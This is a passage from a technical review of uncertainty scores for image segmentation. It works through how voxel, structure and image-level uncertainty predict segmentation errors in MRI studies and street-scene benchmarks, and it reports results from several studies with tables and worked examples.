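A second network that relabels the flagged pixels could do better, but it would have to leave most of them unchanged. Suppose that 220 of 1,000 flagged pixels are wrong and the second network corrects 90% of these. If it also mislabels 20% of the 780 correct pixels, it fixes 198 pixels and introduces 156 errors, a net gain of 42. If it mislabels 30%, it introduces 234 errors, and the segmentation is worse than before.

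The same applies to human reviewers, because experts also label some pixels differently, especially along edges. If a second observer differed from the reference on 20% of the pixels that Maganti's best pairing deferred, their review would hardly improve the measured accuracy, because the network was wrong on only about 22% of those pixels. Studies that simulate a reviewer by copying in the reference labels therefore give an upper limit on how much review can improve measured accuracy.

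### Correcting regions of a hip scan

Ruckli, Roesler and colleagues (2026), in *Automated error localisation and correction techniques for deep-learning-based segmentation of 3D MRI*, simulated such a reviewer on hip scans. Their network outlined the cartilage and the labrum, a rim of tissue around the hip socket. They trained it on 60 scans, tuned the method on 15 and tested it on 25. They measured uncertainty as the entropy of the averaged output of five networks. They also tried dropout, with up to five passes, but kept the ensemble because it segmented better, so the study is only indirect evidence about dropout.

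One study compared the uncertainty with two error maps. The first contained every difference from the manual labels. The second contained only failures, leaving out thin differences at the surface that a user would not bother to correct. The average calibration error per patient was 3.4% for all errors and 14.3% for failures. The largest gap between uncertainty and error rate in any bin was 41% for failures, compared with 12.7% for all errors. Much of the uncertainty lay along tissue edges, where experts also disagree, so the network was underconfident about failures and a voxel's uncertainty was a poor estimate of the chance that it needed correcting.

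To get a more useful signal, Ruckli and colleagues averaged the uncertainty over supervoxels, which are groups of neighbouring voxels with similar brightness. They combined each average with an estimate of how strongly the region affects clinical measurements such as cartilage volume. A simulated user then corrected the regions in order of risk. In one version the user corrected every voxel in a region, and in the other the user gave the whole region its most common reference label. The table gives the average relative error of the clinical measurements for scans with below-average Dice scores.

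| Regions corrected | Every voxel corrected | One label per region |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| 10 | 5.9% | 6.7% |
| 25 | 3.9% | 5.5% |
| 50 | 2.3% | 3.8% |

Ruckli and colleagues rate the one-label method 88% as effective as full correction after ten regions and 62% after 50, comparing the factors by which the error fell. Measured by the amount of error removed, the one-label method was about 63% as effective after ten regions and 74% after 50, so by this measure it came closer to full correction as the work went on.

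Ruckli and colleagues did not compare the risk order with a random order or with a ranking of single voxels, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the uncertainty and how much from grouping the voxels. They also considered only regions that touched the predicted structure, so their method would never show the user a separate piece of tissue that the network had missed.

### One score for a whole structure

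Many studies need only the volume of a brain structure, so they need to know whether the outline as a whole is reliable. Guha Roy and colleagues built Bayesian QuickNAT for this purpose in 2018. It divides a brain scan into 33 structures and runs 15 passes with a dropout rate of 0.2. They computed four scores for each structure and correlated them with the true Dice score on four datasets. The first two scores fall as the Dice score rises, so their correlations are negative, but the table omits the minus signs.

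| Test scans | Mean voxel uncertainty | Variation in volume | Mean Dice between passes | Area shared by all passes ÷ area covered by any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, same source as training | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Alzheimer's patients and controls | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Children with psychiatric disorders | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Low-resolution scans | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

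Comparing whole masks worked better than averaging voxel values on all four datasets, but only by 0.01 to 0.08. Each structure in each scan counts as one observation in the correlations. Small structures tend to have both lower Dice scores and less agreement between passes, so part of the correlation may reflect differences between structures rather than between good and bad scans.

Guha Roy and colleagues also propose the last score as a direct substitute for the Dice score, because the two differed by only 0.02 to 0.07 on average. This match depends on the number of passes, since each additional pass can only shrink the area that all passes share and enlarge the area that at least one covers, which lowers the score. The average difference also rose to 0.26 when they added strong noise to the scans.

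Guha Roy and colleagues' scores can also be useful without discarding any scan. The group ran regressions that related brain volumes to a diagnosis and gave more weight to scans on which the passes agreed. On 1,112 scans from a study of autism, the weighted regressions reproduced the significant associations from an earlier large study, while the ordinary regression reproduced only the one for the amygdala. For nine of ten structures in a smaller set with manual volumes, at least one of the three weightings brought the estimate closer to the manual result. But the best weighting differed between structures, so a user would not know in advance which to choose.

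### Why a plain mean follows object size

A larger object can have both more total uncertainty and a better Dice score, as in the earlier example of round objects drawn one pixel too small. Averaging the uncertainty over the whole image then ranks the segmentations in the wrong order.

Dividing by the object's size instead can restore the order. Suppose a round object has radius R, every pixel in a band of width w along its outline has uncertainty b, and all other pixels have none. The total uncertainty is then about 2πRwb, and dividing it by the predicted area πR² gives 2wb/R.

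If the network draws the outline d pixels too far in, the Dice score falls short of 1 by about d/R, so as the object gets larger, both quantities shrink in the same way. This works only if the network found the object, because a missed object has no predicted area.

### Finding failed scans

*Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues, 2024) compared image-level scores on six medical datasets of brain tumours, hearts, prostates, Covid-19 lesions and kidney tumours. Most test sets included scans from other hospitals, other scanners or a different mix of patients. The researchers trained networks with a dropout rate of 0.5 in the middle layers. They compared a single pass, dropout with 10 passes (5 for kidneys) and ensembles of five networks, using the area under the risk-coverage curve with 1 − Dice as the risk.

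The mean entropy of a single pass was usually among the worst scores, and it clearly beat a random order only on the heart and prostate scans. The best score was the average Dice score between pairs of masks from the ensemble, and the same score computed from dropout passes was a close second. On the kidney and Covid-19 scans, the Dice score of the accepted scans, averaged over all levels of coverage, could be more than 0.1 higher with the best method than with mean entropy.

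Part of that difference comes from the ensemble's better segmentations, but pairwise Dice also beat the mean entropy when both came from the ensemble. It probably helps that pairwise Dice measures disagreement relative to the size of the object, as the Dice score itself does, and that it compares final masks, so uncertain edge pixels with the same label in every mask do not count.

Other remedies were less reliable. Leaving out the edges or using only the most uncertain patch helped only slightly at best. Models that learned to predict the Dice score from the uncertainty map did better on most datasets but failed badly on the prostate, which had only 26 training scans. A model with five simple inputs, including the object's size and the number of separate pieces in the mask, did at least as well as one with many texture measurements.

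Pairwise Dice can't detect a mistake that every mask contains. In one kidney scan, all five networks marked the same tissue outside the kidneys, so the score didn't reveal the error. *Liver cancer segmentator*, a tool for outlining tumours that have spread to the liver, bases its confidence score on pairwise Dice among five models, so it can fail in the same way.

Guarino and colleagues found similar problems with the plain average over all pixels on maps made mostly with dropout. In 6 of their 10 tests of recognising unfamiliar images, this average performed close to chance. As the size effect would predict, it did well when the unfamiliar images showed malignant lung nodules, which are larger than the benign ones in the training data. It ranked last of all the scores at finding failed segmentations.

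The best score for finding failures was the mean uncertainty of the N most uncertain pixels, where N is the number of pixels the network labelled foreground. If the round object in the example is large compared with the uncertain band, this score is 2wb/R, the same as dividing the total uncertainty by the predicted area.

Guarino and colleagues also combined several scores. They computed the scores for images like those in training, fitted a statistical model to them, and measured how unusual a new image's scores were. The combined score was among the best methods for both tasks on average, but it separated familiar from unfamiliar tissue images poorly on one collection, and it needs enough ordinary images to fit the model.

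A plain average can still be useful within one kind of task, as it was when Wong and colleagues sorted patients by entropy. Kahl and colleagues found that the choice of aggregation can matter more than the choice of uncertainty method, so users should test several scores on their own images.

### Choosing which regions to keep

A system such as a self-driving car may need to decide about each predicted region, for example one car or one patch of pavement. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure Prediction to Component Selection in Semantic Segmentation*, tested such decisions on street scenes with three segmentation networks. A region counted as a failure if it overlapped no true region of its class. They used a simple statistical model to forecast each region's chance of failure from its size, shape and predicted probabilities. They then discarded the riskiest 10% of regions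 in each image and counted the failures among the rest. They did not use dropout, but their results apply to any score that ranks regions.

A higher AUROC did not always lead to a better selection. On 200 Cityscapes images, an adapted version of MetaSeg, an established method for predicting failed regions, had a higher AUROC than the simple forecast (0.842 vs. 0.838), but slightly more of the regions kept with MetaSeg were failures (24.7% vs. 24.5%). AUROC compares failed and successful regions across the whole dataset, while the selection depends only on which regions fall among the riskiest 10% of their own image. Kang and colleagues note that the two measures also weight the images differently, so they don't attribute the reversal to one cause.

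Ranking by the entropy of the forecast did worse than either, with 26.4% failures among the kept regions. Entropy is highest at a failure chance of 50%, so a region with a 95% chance of failure has low entropy and is kept. MetaSeg beat this entropy ranking in all 12 combinations of network and image set. It was clearly worse than the simple forecast in ten of them and not clearly different in the other two. A new score can therefore look useful only because it is compared with a weak ranking.

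Discarding a tenth of the regions also left many failures. On images taken in fog, rain, snow or at night, 48% to 59% of the remaining regions were failures, depending on the network and the ranking. These figures exclude objects that the network missed completely, because a missed object has no predicted region to rank.
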